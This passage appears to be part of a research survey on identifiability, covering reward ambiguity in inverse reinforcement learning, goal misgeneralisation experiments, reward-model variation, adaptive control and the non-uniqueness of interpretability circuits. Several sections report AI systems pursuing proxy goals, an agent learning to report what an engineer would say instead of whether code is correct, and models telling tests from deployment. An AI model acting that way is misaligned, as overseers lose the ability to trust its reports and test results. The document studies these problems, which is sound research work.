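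*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the failure on orbits to how the network received its data. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin a random code at the start of training. The codes for neighbouring positions were therefore no more alike than those for distant ones, and the network only partly recovered the order of the positions during training. Without a good spatial map, it had little chance of representing the distance in Newton's law.

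Liu and colleagues instead gave transformers continuous coordinates, with added noise in training to stop small prediction errors from accumulating. With access to a long stretch of the orbit, a transformer learned to fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler might have done. When they restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of force. For a short time step $\Delta t$, a Newtonian prediction needs only the last two positions:

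$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} - \frac{GM\,r_t}{\|r_t\|^3}\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $r_t$ is the planet's position relative to the sun, $M$ is the sun's mass and $G$ is the gravitational constant.

The context length thus acted as an inductive bias that determined which of two world models the network learned. On undisturbed orbits, continuing the ellipse and calculating the force give nearly the same predictions, so accuracy there can't show which method a network uses. If a passing star pulled the planet off its ellipse, continuing the ellipse would fail, but calculating the force could still work as long as the calculation included the star's pull.

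## What does success show about a system's goals?

An agent with a perfect model of its environment could use that model to pursue almost any goal. Most of the world-model theorems assume that the observer already knows the agent's goal. An observer who doesn't know the goal must also infer it from behaviour, and successful behaviour is compatible with many goals.

### Many rewards for the same behaviour

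Researchers usually represent a goal as a reward function $R(s,a,s')$, which gives the reward an agent receives when action $a$ takes it from state $s$ to state $s'$. The agent's return is the sum of its rewards, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return. In reinforcement learning, the engineer supplies the reward and the agent searches for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring the reward from an observed policy.

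*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes a basic obstacle called degeneracy, in which a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. An extreme example, from The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. More demonstrations don't solve the problem. According to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't identify the reward. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward that separates the observed policy from worse ones as much as possible. This narrows the choice, but it does so with a rule that comes from the observer and not from the data.

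An observer can also invent a reward for any fixed policy by assigning 1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. The claim that an agent maximises some reward is therefore uninformative unless the observer restricts which rewards are allowed.

An agent starts on square 0 of a corridor of seven squares, numbered from −3 to 3. It moves one square at a time, and the episode ends when it reaches either end. During training, the coin is always on square 3. Suppose the reward is $w_1$ for reaching the coin plus $w_2$ for reaching the right-hand end. The designer intends $(w_1, w_2) = (1,0)$, which rewards reaching the coin, while $(0,1)$ rewards going right. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, three steps to the right earn $0.81\,(w_1+w_2)$ and three steps to the left earn nothing. After training, the designer moves the coin to square −3, so going left earns $0.81\,w_1$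 and going right earns $0.81\,w_2$.

| Reward $(w_1, w_2)$ | Best direction in training | Best direction after the coin moves |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), "reach the coin" | right | left |
| (0, 1), "go right" | right | right |
| (0.7, 0.3) | right | left |
| (5, −4) | right | left |
| (−1, 2) | right | right |

This is the two-weight regression example again, with the coin and the right-hand end in place of $x_1$ and $x_2$. The regression data fixed the sum of the weights at 2, but optimal behaviour here shows only that the sum is positive. The agent in the last row collects a coin in every training episode, even though it would avoid the coin if it could.

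### Which ambiguities are harmless?

Some of this freedom has no practical consequences. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes to a reward leave various kinds of data the same, and which leave the results of various applications the same. The data are sufficient for an application if every change to the reward that leaves the data the same also leaves the result the same. This extends the condition on null spaces from the linear case to rewards.

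Potential shaping changes the reward without changing which policies are optimal. It adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step, where $\Phi$ can be any function of the state that is zero where the episode ends. Over a whole episode the added terms cancel, except for $-\Phi$ of the starting state, which is the same for every route. In the training corridor, let $\Phi$ be the best return still available from each square under the reward $(1,0)$. After shaping, every step to the right earns 0, even the step onto the coin, and a step to the left from the start earns $-0.15$, so the optimal policy is the same as before. Optimal policies stay the same whatever the transition probabilities, so potential shaping is as harmless as rescaling the weights around a hidden unit.

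A change that Skalse and colleagues call $S'$-redistribution is less safe. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each outcome has the same average as a reward of 10 for A and −8 for B, so an agent has no reason to behave differently. If the environment changes and A now occurs 90 per cent of the time, the averages become 1 and 8.2. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the data can't distinguish between rewards that differ in this way, a reward that fits the data perfectly can give any average for an action whose transition probabilities have changed. The result requires that the reward can depend on the outcome of a step as well as on the action.

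| Unlimited data of this kind | What remains open about the reward |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Choices by an agent whose mistakes are rarer when they cost more | potential shaping and $S'$-redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of all possible stretches of behaviour | rewards for steps that can't occur |

An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its goals than a perfect one. In the model Skalse and colleagues use, an agent choosing between two actions takes the better one 73 per cent of the time if its advantage is 1 unit and 88 per cent of the time if its advantage is 2, so an observer can infer the size of the advantage from how often the agent makes mistakes. But the observer has to know the formula relating the two, and human demonstrators rarely follow it exactly.

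### Reward models that differ by seed

Developers of language models ask people to choose between two answers to a prompt, and train a network called a reward model to give the preferred answers higher scores. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Unlimited comparisons of all possible behaviour would, in theory, determine the reward almost completely, but the actual comparisons cover a limited sample of answers, and the language model's answers change as it trains.

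Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much this leaves open. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times with further seeds. This gave 25 reward models for each task and size, with very similar accuracy on held-out data:

| Parameters | Summaries of Reddit posts: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | Helpful replies | Factual consistency |
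|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8% (0.3) | 66.7% (0.7) | 86.7% (0.9) |
| 770 million | 69.3% (0.7) | 68.5% (0.4) | 88.3% (1.2) |
| 3 billion | 71.4% (0.8) | 69.2% (0.6) | 91.3% (0.5) |

Eisenstein and colleagues used one reward model to select the best of several answers, then scored that answer with the others. Reward models from other pretraining runs gave the selected answers much lower scores than reward models from the same run did, and the gap did not disappear in the larger models. For Reddit summaries and helpful replies, two reward models from different pretraining runs selected different answers out of 16 more than half the time. The lower scores suggest that these differences matter, although the figure alone could mean little because several of the 16 answers may be almost equally good. When the researchers trained a language model to maximise one reward model's score, the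 reward models' scores for its answers differed more than they had before.

Combining the scores of five reward models from different pretraining runs helped, but it couldn't correct errors that all five shared. Language models trained for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long. So agreement among reward models from different seeds doesn't show that they have learned what people prefer.

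The same experiment shows that an ambiguity can be harmless in one use and harmful in another. Adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change how the answers compare. But if each reward model has its own constant, the median of their scores is meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

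### Agents that run past the coin

In goal misgeneralisation, a system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal other than the one its training was meant to instil. The best-known example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). It uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to a random accessible place, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The agent still avoided the obstacles, so it had not lost its skills in general.

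The success rate alone can hide this result. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the usual way collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so the higher rate is not good evidence of a moderately strong preference for coins. Langosco and colleagues made a similar check by counting how often an agent would pick up an invisible coin. Their agents missed real coins less often than in this baseline, so the coin may have had some influence on them.

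A little variety in training can change the outcome. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin placed at random in the last fifth of each level, and their agent collected coins anywhere in the level. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels was enough to change the agent's behaviour.

### How often must the goals come apart in training?

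In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied smaller percentages. They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy (the wrong goal) does badly on the true goal. In the corridor, a level with the coin on the left is distinguishing. If 1 per cent of training levels are distinguishing, an agent that always goes right has an average return of 0.802, while the best possible is 0.81. A training procedure that stops within 1 per cent of the best return could stop with this agent.

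Their first theorem generalises this calculation. If returns lie between 0 and 1, ignoring the true goal in a fraction $\alpha$ of levels lowers the average return by at most $\alpha$. So if training tolerates a shortfall of at least $\alpha$, there is an acceptable policy that pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment. The theorem doesn't imply that training will find this policy.

To see whether it does, they trained agents on three kinds of maze and varied the proportion of distinguishing levels from 0.001 to 10 per cent:

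| Task | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Proportion needed with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | cheese in the top-left corner | cheese elsewhere | about 10% |
| Reach the cheese | cheese on a dish | cheese and dish apart | about 1% |
| Open chests with keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | about 10% |

Below these proportions, agents did well on the usual levels but pursued the proxy in the distinguishing ones. In the third task, for example, there were more keys than agents could use, and agents gave too much priority to collecting them. Even a small proportion of distinguishing levels determines the right goal in principle, much as a faint extra sine wave can determine a controller's parameters, but the signal may be too weak to influence training. Training for much longer helped slightly in the dish task.

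Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore recommend minimising worst-case regret instead of maximising average return. In the corridor with 1 per cent distinguishing levels, always going right has an average regret of only 0.0081 but a worst-case regret of 0.81. An adversary that selects high-regret levels would keep putting the coin on the left until the agent went there. The researchers prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is close enough to the minimum can't lose much by pursuing the proxy in any of the levels considered.

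In practice the adversary has to find the distinguishing levels and estimate the regret. The best version, which could calculate the highest possible return exactly, prevented misgeneralisation in all three tasks even when only 0.001 per cent of levels were distinguishing. When the same method had to estimate the highest return from experience, it did worse than ordinary training on the keys and chests task. The approach also assumes the designer can supply correct rewards in the unusual levels.

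### Predicting which goal an agent acquires

Knowing that several goals fit the training data doesn't tell us which one an agent will acquire. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict this from the agent's training history. Each agent learned to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Some then trained on a different object. Brown and Young tested the agents in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one the agent reached first. They used all 276 pairs from 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair.

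The agents chose fairly consistently between these objects, although nothing in training required them to. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing one object over another as depending on the difference between their scores. For 108 agents, scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted, in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs, which object the agent would choose more often. Shape generally influenced the choice more than colour, and crosses had the most influence. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second.

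To explain these patterns, they assume that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and that training raises these values until the current goal is valuable enough. In a simplified version, all features are equally easy to learn and a goal needs a total value of 4. An agent that first learns to reach a red cross ends with values of 2 for red and 2 for cross. A black cross then already has a value of 2, so training on it adds 1 to black and 1 to cross.

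| Feature | After the red cross | After the black cross |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 2 |
| Black | 0 | 1 |
| Cross | 2 | 3 |

The agent keeps its preference for red. Cross becomes more valuable, and black gains less value than it would have from a fresh start, because cross already supplies part of the required value. If the agent must choose between a red ring and a black ring, the model predicts that it will reach the red one in about 73 per cent of the cases where it reaches either, even though its latest goal was black. Each stage moves the values to the nearest point that satisfies the current objective, as gradient descent did in the two-weight example.

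The full model allows some features to be easier to learn than others, and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. It has 57 parameters shared by all 298 agents in the larger dataset. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training predicted the choices of agents with two stages better than the alternatives did. Ignoring the first stage made the predictions clearly worse, but ignoring the order of the stages made little difference.

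Brown and Young used one network architecture and one simple task, and trained each agent with a single seed. They argue that the many related training histories partly make up for this. But the experiment doesn't directly measure how much two agents with identical histories would differ, which was the main question in the seed experiments on classifiers.

### The argument from ambiguity

Friedl and colleagues give a general argument that training can produce an agent with the wrong goal. They call an agent robustly capable on a set of distributions if it behaves optimally in each of them. Let $U$ be the training objective and $\tilde U$ some other objective. The premises are:

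1. In every training distribution, $U$ and $\tilde U$ have the same optimal policies.
2. In some new distribution, every policy that is optimal for $\tilde U$ does very badly by $U$.
3. The training strategy may return any agent that is robustly capable with respect to $U$ in training.

An agent that always optimises $\tilde U$ behaves optimally in training, because $\tilde U$ and $U$ agree there, so the strategy may return it. In the new distribution, the agent would still pursue $\tilde U$, and it would do very badly by $U$ where the two objectives disagree.

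The argument is valid, so any dispute has to be about the premises. Just one training level in a thousand that distinguishes the two objectives would break the condition that they agree exactly in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem covers that case, since real training tolerates small losses. It's usually easy to imagine a new distribution in which two objectives diverge, but that distribution may never arise in practice.

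The most doubtful assumption is that training favours no capable agent over another, and the experiments contradict it. Standard CoinRun training reliably produced agents that ran to the wall, and Brown and Young's agents favoured shape over colour. But the argument needs only that training can return the agent that pursues $\tilde U$. An inductive bias blocks the conclusion if it excludes that agent, and makes misgeneralisation more likely if it favours that agent. The lemma shows only that misgeneralisation can happen, so engineers still need experiments to find out how likely it is.

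Friedl and colleagues also consider an agent that learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels. If the engineer makes predictable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent will copy them, because copying them earns the most reward. This problem is a conflict between training and deployment, not underspecification. If the labels are all correct in training but subtle bugs would fool the engineer later, the lemma applies, and training may produce an agent that reports what the engineer would say even when the code is wrong.

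### Are there definite goals to discover?

In the lemma, pursuing a goal means only behaving optimally for it. Many discussions of AI also assume that the system contains a goal which causes its behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness has no objective measure. In their view, measuring goal-directedness shows how well an observer's model fits a system, rather than a property of the system itself.

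Rajcic and Søgaard mainly target a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is goal-directed to the extent that its behaviour can be predicted by assuming it is optimising some utility function. They imagine a mouse that runs towards cheese in a maze. Its goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and it might want the cheese now or later. They see no general way to tell a goal apart from a slightly more detailed version of it. Also, if there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse looking for cheese behaves the same as one that wanders at random.

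Much of this is the identification problem again. A mouse in a maze without cheese is like a controller with a constant reference, because neither situation tests the difference in question. An experimenter could replace the cheese with another piece to find out whether the mouse wants that particular piece or any piece. More detailed descriptions of the mouse's goal therefore often make different predictions, which its behavior can test. When two descriptions make the same predictions in every possible situation, choosing between them is a matter of convenience.

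Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system, because different internal mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained a separate classifier to identify a network's task from its raw weights. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode their goals directly.

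The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Consider a network with one hidden unit that computes $abx$. The weights $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ both give $x$, while $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ both give $-x$. A linear classifier that receives $a$ and $b$ can't separate the first pair from the second. With more hidden units, a nonlinear classifier may also need far more than 1,000 examples to learn the pattern. But an observer could run a network on examples from both tasks and see which it performs well, unless one solution works for both. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the type of classifier might explain the failure, but they consider this unlikely because linear and nonlinear classifiers both failed. The task a classifier performs is also a limited stand-in for an agent's goal.

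Their point about the environment's role is harder to answer. A mouse that looks only for something yellow can reach cheese because the cheese in its maze is yellow. The mouse need not represent cheese internally, so "it wants cheese" partly describes the maze. Similarly, "it wants the coin" described the CoinRun agent well only while the coin stayed by the wall.

### A parameter or a description?

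If a plant has the assumed form, the controller's gains have correct values. Some artificial agents have an equally definite goal, because a programmer wrote the utility function they use to choose their actions. An observer might be unable to infer that goal from a few games or journeys, but someone could read it in the code.

A trained network need not contain anything comparable, but it does have a definite policy, which determines how it will respond when the coin moves even if nobody has moved the coin yet. Before the test, this response is already a fact about the network, which the observer doesn't know and can't choose. A reward function summarises the policy, but even complete knowledge of the policy wouldn't determine the reward's scale or potential-based shaping. If goals resemble parameters, an observer can hope to identify only a class of rewards that all imply the same behaviour.

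The summary may also be inaccurate, because a simple reward, like the simplified model in Åström's self-tuning regulator, may not match the system exactly. Brown and Young's scores predict most choices between objects, which would be surprising if goals existed only in the observer's mind, but they get about one pair in ten wrong. They also describe graded preferences for several colours and shapes, so saying that an agent's goal is the red cross leaves out much of what it would do. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such descriptions can be useful tools. The disagreement matters most when someone treats a description that worked in one set of situations as a fixed cause that will operate in all others.

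### Current language models

The experiments with a known intended goal used systems much smaller than today's leading language models. Brown and Young's networks have 4.8 million parameters, and the largest models in Eisenstein and colleagues' 25-model sets have 3 billion. Language models also go through several stages of training with different objectives, so early preferences could plausibly persist in them too. Brown and Young cite Betley and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task made it misbehave much more broadly, so training can change a model's behaviour in situations that the new data don't cover.

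Other researchers have examined the written reasoning of language models and reported goals that depart from the models' instructions. Rajcic and Søgaard object that interpreting this reasoning is subjective and that the test scenarios may not resemble real use. They would prefer to observe agents in realistic simulations, though they concede that the way people use these agents keeps changing.

A simulation may be less informative if the model recognises it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real-world deployment. If a model could always do so, "behave well" and "behave well when this looks like a test" would lead to the same behaviour in every test, just as "reach the coin" and "go right" did in the training corridor. A perfect score would fit both goals equally well, and more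 tests would not show which one the model had.

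## What further evidence can tell the candidates apart?

If two candidates have responded identically in every situation so far, repeating those situations won't tell them apart. An engineer can instead try new inputs, get more out of old data, add assumptions, compare several trained models or look inside the system. Trying new inputs is the most direct remedy, but it has a drawback in a running control loop.

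### Probing a plant

The regulator that settled on the false model $(a,b) = (0.770, 0.5)$ always set its input to $-0.461y$. With that input, the false model and the true one, $(1,1)$, make the same predictions. If the engineer adds a small random signal $v$ with variance $\sigma^2$ to the input, the true model predicts an average next output of $0.539y + v$, while the false model predicts $0.539y + 0.5v$. Each observation then adds an average of $\sigma^2/8$ to the log odds in favour of the true model. Starting from even odds, reaching 20 to 1 takes about $24/\sigma^2$ steps.

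The extra signal also disturbs the output and uses up input, which raises the average cost by $2.71\sigma^2$ per step.

| Variance of the probing signal | Steps to reach 20 to 1 | Extra cost per step | Total cost of probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 2,400 | 0.027 | 65 |
| 0.1 | 240 | 0.27 | 65 |

The total is the same for weak and strong signals. Switching to the true model then saves 0.091 per step, which makes up for the probing after about 710 further steps. If the plant will run for less time than that, keeping the false model is better. If the plant can tolerate the disturbance, a strong, short probe is better here because the regulator stops using the inferior gain sooner.

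Control engineers study this trade-off under the name dual control, which Alexander Feldbaum introduced around 1960. The input a dual controller applies both steers the plant and generates information about it. An optimal dual controller would calculate how much each possible input would reveal about the plant and how much that information would improve later control. For most plants this calculation is too hard to do exactly, so engineers often choose a probing signal by hand.

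In adaptive control, an engineer may have little freedom to choose a reference signal that would tell the candidate parameter values apart. Patel and Maity (2025), in *Exponentially Stable Combined Adaptive Control under Finite Excitation Condition*, note that the reference signal depends on the task and that enriching it may degrade performance.

### Labels where the candidates disagree

The stress tests of D'Amour and colleagues serve as probes for trained networks. New training data can do more, because it can change which model the engineer gets. For example, minimax-regret training searches for game levels in which an agent pursuing a wrong goal does badly.

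Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, propose finding the rival hypotheses first and then collecting only the labels needed to choose between them. In their running example, the training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier could learn to recognise the animals or the backgrounds, and labelling one photograph of a cow in a desert would show which is right.

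DivDis trains one network with several output layers, called heads, which must all fit the labelled training data. On unlabelled data from the new setting, training also reduces the mutual information between each pair of heads, which measures how much one head's answers reveal about the other's. Rewarding disagreement alone wouldn't be enough, because one head could reverse another's answers on the new data while relying on the same features. The engineer then labels the new examples on which the heads differ most and keeps the head that does best on them.

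In experiments where a misleading feature matched the right answer in every training example, DivDis with four labels from the new setting outperformed two fine-tuning methods that used 128. This is plausible because labeling an example can't help choose between the heads if they all agree on it.

However, the engineer can only use the labels to choose among the heads that training has found. If two heads in the two-weight example have the weights $(1,1)$ and $(2.5,-0.5)$, they output 1 and 2.5 for the input $(1,0)$. The correct answer is 2, so the second head is closer but still wrong. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) reports that DivDis and a similar method are highly sensitive to the network's architecture and pretraining, and that adding more hypotheses did not make up for a less suitable inductive bias. DivDis also needs unlabelled examples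 from the new setting, so the engineer must have some idea of what that setting will be. *CoinRun* reports solving goal misgeneralisation in that game with a related method, but the algorithm is proprietary, so it is hard for others to tell why it worked.

*Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains why it can fail to train a single model and label only the examples it is unsure about. A model that has learned a misleading feature also bases its confidence on that feature, so it may be confident and wrong on the examples that would correct it. For example, a classifier that relies on backgrounds would confidently classify the cow in the desert as a camel, so this method would not select that image for labeling.

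Another approach is to collect data from several environments and look for features whose relation to the label stays the same in all of them. According to *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), the right features can remain unidentifiable even with unlimited data if the environments don't differ in how the misleading features behave. A few varied environments can therefore be more informative than many similar ones, and photos from more pastures would not help the cow classifier.

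### Remembering the informative moments

An adaptive controller often receives informative data during start-up but doesn't use them again. In the two-gain example, the plant is $\dot y = ay + bu$, and the controller doesn't know that $a = b = 1$. Once the output has settled at 1, the input is $-1$ and the equation becomes $0 = a - b$, which shows only that the two parameters are equal. But suppose the output passed through 0.5 on the way up, while the gains were $(1,-2)$. The input was then $1 - 2\times0.5 = 0$ and the output was rising at a rate of 0.5, so $0.5 = 0.5a$ and $a = 1$. Together, the two measurements determine both parameters.

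Concurrent learning stores such measurements and keeps learning from them. Let $w_i = (y_i, u_i)$ be the stored signals, $z_i$ the stored rates of change and $\theta = (a,b)$ the estimates. A simple form of the update law is

$$\dot\theta = \sum_i w_i\,(z_i - w_i^\top\theta), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \dot d = -\Big(\sum_i w_iw_i^\top\Big)d$$

for the parameter error $d$. With the measurements $(0.5, 0)$ and $(1,-1)$, the matrix in brackets has eigenvalues of about 2.13 and 0.12. Both are positive, so the error shrinks exponentially even if the output never moves again, and its slowest component halves about every six time units.

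This method needs only finite excitation, which means enough informative signals in one window of time, rather than persistent excitation. Patel and Maity point out that an engineer can check for finite excitation while the controller is running, because it depends only on past data.

*System Identification and Control Using Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks without Persistent Excitation* extends the method to all the layers of a deep network. Rescaling a network's weights can leave its function unchanged, so the paper defines the ideal weights as those that minimise the approximation error plus a penalty on large weights, within a bounded region. The weights converge to a neighbourhood of these ideal values if, from some time onwards, the stored data excite the gradient of the network's output in every direction of weight space. The size of the neighbourhood depends on disturbances, the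 approximation error and the penalty.

In simulations, the network approximated the plant's dynamics 40.5 to 73.6 per cent better than a baseline. On data from outside the plant's trajectory, the improvements were about 59 and 75 per cent. The tracking error was similar to the baseline's, so an engineer would not have noticed the better model from tracking error alone.

Stored data can be useful even if they don't identify the whole plant. *Data-Driven Robust Model Reference Adaptive Control with Parameter Convergence* (Wang, Baldi and van Waarde, 2026) proves that, without noise, the control gains can converge to correct values even when the data leave some of the plant's parameters undetermined. For instance, if a plant has two actuators and the engineer has used only one, the data contain no information about the other, but a controller may not need that actuator. With noise, the gains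 converge to approximately correct values, and the paper derives how much noise the data can contain while the resulting loop is still guaranteed to be stable. All these guarantees assume that the plant stays the same, since old measurements don't describe a plant that has changed.

### Assumptions that narrow the choice

An assumption can reduce the number of candidates when no further data are available. A minimal internal model has no surplus factor to determine, and a penalty on large weights favours solutions with small weights among those that fit. Knowledge of the subject can also narrow the choice, but it needs to be correct. Suppose an epidemic has $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$, and an epidemiologist wrongly assumes that people are infectious for five days instead of ten. The early growth rate of 0.2 then implies $\beta = 0.4$. These wrong values also fit the early case counts, but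 they give a forecast peak of 15 per cent of the population instead of 30.

Cost-biased estimation uses an assumption that the data can correct more easily. Self-confirming models always overstate the lowest achievable cost, so Campi and Kumar tilt the estimates towards models that promise a low one. For the first-order plant, the regulator chooses the $(a,b)$ that minimises

$$\sum_{s<t}\big(y_{s+1} - a\,y_s - b\,u_s\big)^2 + \mu_t\,J(a,b),$$

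where $J(a,b)$ is the lowest average cost that the model predicts. The weight $\mu_t$ must grow without limit, but more slowly than $\log t$, so that the bias doesn't overwhelm the evidence.

Suppose an unlucky start has left the false model $(0.770, 0.5)$ with a total squared error 0.2 lower than the true model's. While the regulator uses the false model's gain, both totals grow equally and the gap stays at 0.2. But the predicted cost is 0.091 lower under the true model, so the bias favours that model by $0.091\mu_t$, which eventually exceeds any fixed gap. With $\mu_t = \sqrt{\ln t}$, the bias overcomes a gap of 0.2 after about 120 steps. A gap of 0.5 would take about $10^{13}$ steps, so in practice the engineer would need to multiply the bias by a constant, at the risk of overriding good evidence early on.

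The bias also leads the regulator to try the gain computed from a model that predicts a low control cost. If the prediction is wrong, this test can reveal it. A penalty on large weights does not lead to such a test.

Campi and Kumar prove that the long-run average cost reaches the true optimum for almost every plant. They assume that the true parameters lie within a known bounded set, the regulator measures the plant's full state, and the noise is independent and Gaussian. The guarantee concerns an average over all time, so it allows the regulator to use destabilising gains on rare occasions.

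### When several models agree

Training several models reveals some of what the data leave open. If two classifiers give an image different labels, at least one is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. The two ResNet-50s disagreed on 51 per cent of ObjectNet images, so their average error rate had to be at least 25.5 per cent. Average accuracy on ObjectNet was about 26 per cent, so the actual error rate was about 74 per cent, and most of the errors would have gone unnoticed in this comparison.

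Agreement can be much more misleading when the models share a bias. Suppose an engineer trains many copies of the two-weight model and draws each starting weight at random with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. Training preserves the difference between the weights, so the predictions for the input $(1,0)$ have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.007. The right answer is 2, which is about 140 standard deviations away, so an engineer who took the spread as a measure of uncertainty would rule it out.

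If the starting weights had a standard deviation of 1 instead, the predictions would have a standard deviation of 0.7, and the engineer would see that the data don't determine the answer. An ensemble is informative only to the extent that its members vary in directions the data don't constrain. Lee and colleagues observe that an ordinary ensemble of networks is still biased toward simple functions, because every member is.

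### Looking inside a network

Evidence from inside systems can sometimes tell them apart when a given kind of behavioural test cannot. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) construct two small networks, one with feedback connections and one without, that have the same input–output relation at a chosen delay, so no number of input–output tests at that delay can tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

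Researchers in mechanistic interpretability usually have a more ambitious aim, to find the algorithm that a network carries out. They often start by looking for a circuit, a part of the network that can do the task on its own. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's criteria lead to a unique explanation. They used networks small enough that they could enumerate the candidates.

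One of these networks had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers tested every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. The units in each circuit could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in an average of 536 ways, which makes more than 45,000 interpretations in all. The researchers also started with two algorithms for XOR and searched for units that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced the units' signals with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 different mappings onto the network.

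When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, which suggests that more varied tasks leave fewer rival explanations. XOR has only four input combinations, so it is a weak test of any explanation. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models might be different.

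Later work found similar ambiguity in language models. A common task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), Chen, Jin and colleagues searched GPT-2 for circuits that do this task, with a penalty for reusing connections from a circuit they had already found. Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, were both 100 per cent accurate but shared only 96 connections.

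They conclude that a circuit is one of many valid ways to do the task. But when they disabled the first circuit and left everything else running, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, although nearly all of the second circuit was still in place. Either the 96 connections the circuits share matter a great deal or the rest of the network interferes with the second circuit. So a circuit that can do the task in isolation may not be able to replace another within the whole network.

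*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes underspecification from overdetermination, in which several pathways in the network are each sufficient for the behaviour, so more than one causal account can be correct. It recommends restricting the allowed explanations to reduce underspecification, and making more targeted interventions to deal with overdetermination. It also recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights, because many methods produce plausible explanations even there.

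Two studies from 2026 disagree about whether different circuits compute the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, using words of different frequencies. The circuits differed in structure, but those found with rare words also worked on common ones and vice versa. In the four larger models, a core of connections shared across most of the frequency bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small networks that had learned two separate rules.

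Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, instead varied the method of analysis, applying thousands of combinations of published settings to GPT-2 on a name-completion task. He turned each circuit into a standard statement about where in the network the behaviour arises and how widely it is distributed. The statements differed in 73 per cent of pairs. The most common statement located the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common in late layers. The circuits' functional agreement was also barely above chance. So repeated runs of one method may find interchangeable circuits, while a different but equally defensible method gives another account. Both studies used small models, and Mahale's covers only one model and one task.

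More specific questions can have clearer answers. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a language model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. This could mean either that the 12 neurons carried information about the city in question or that they supplied a nearly constant signal that the answer depended on. Replacing their values with those from questions about other cities had almost no effect, which showed that the second explanation was correct.

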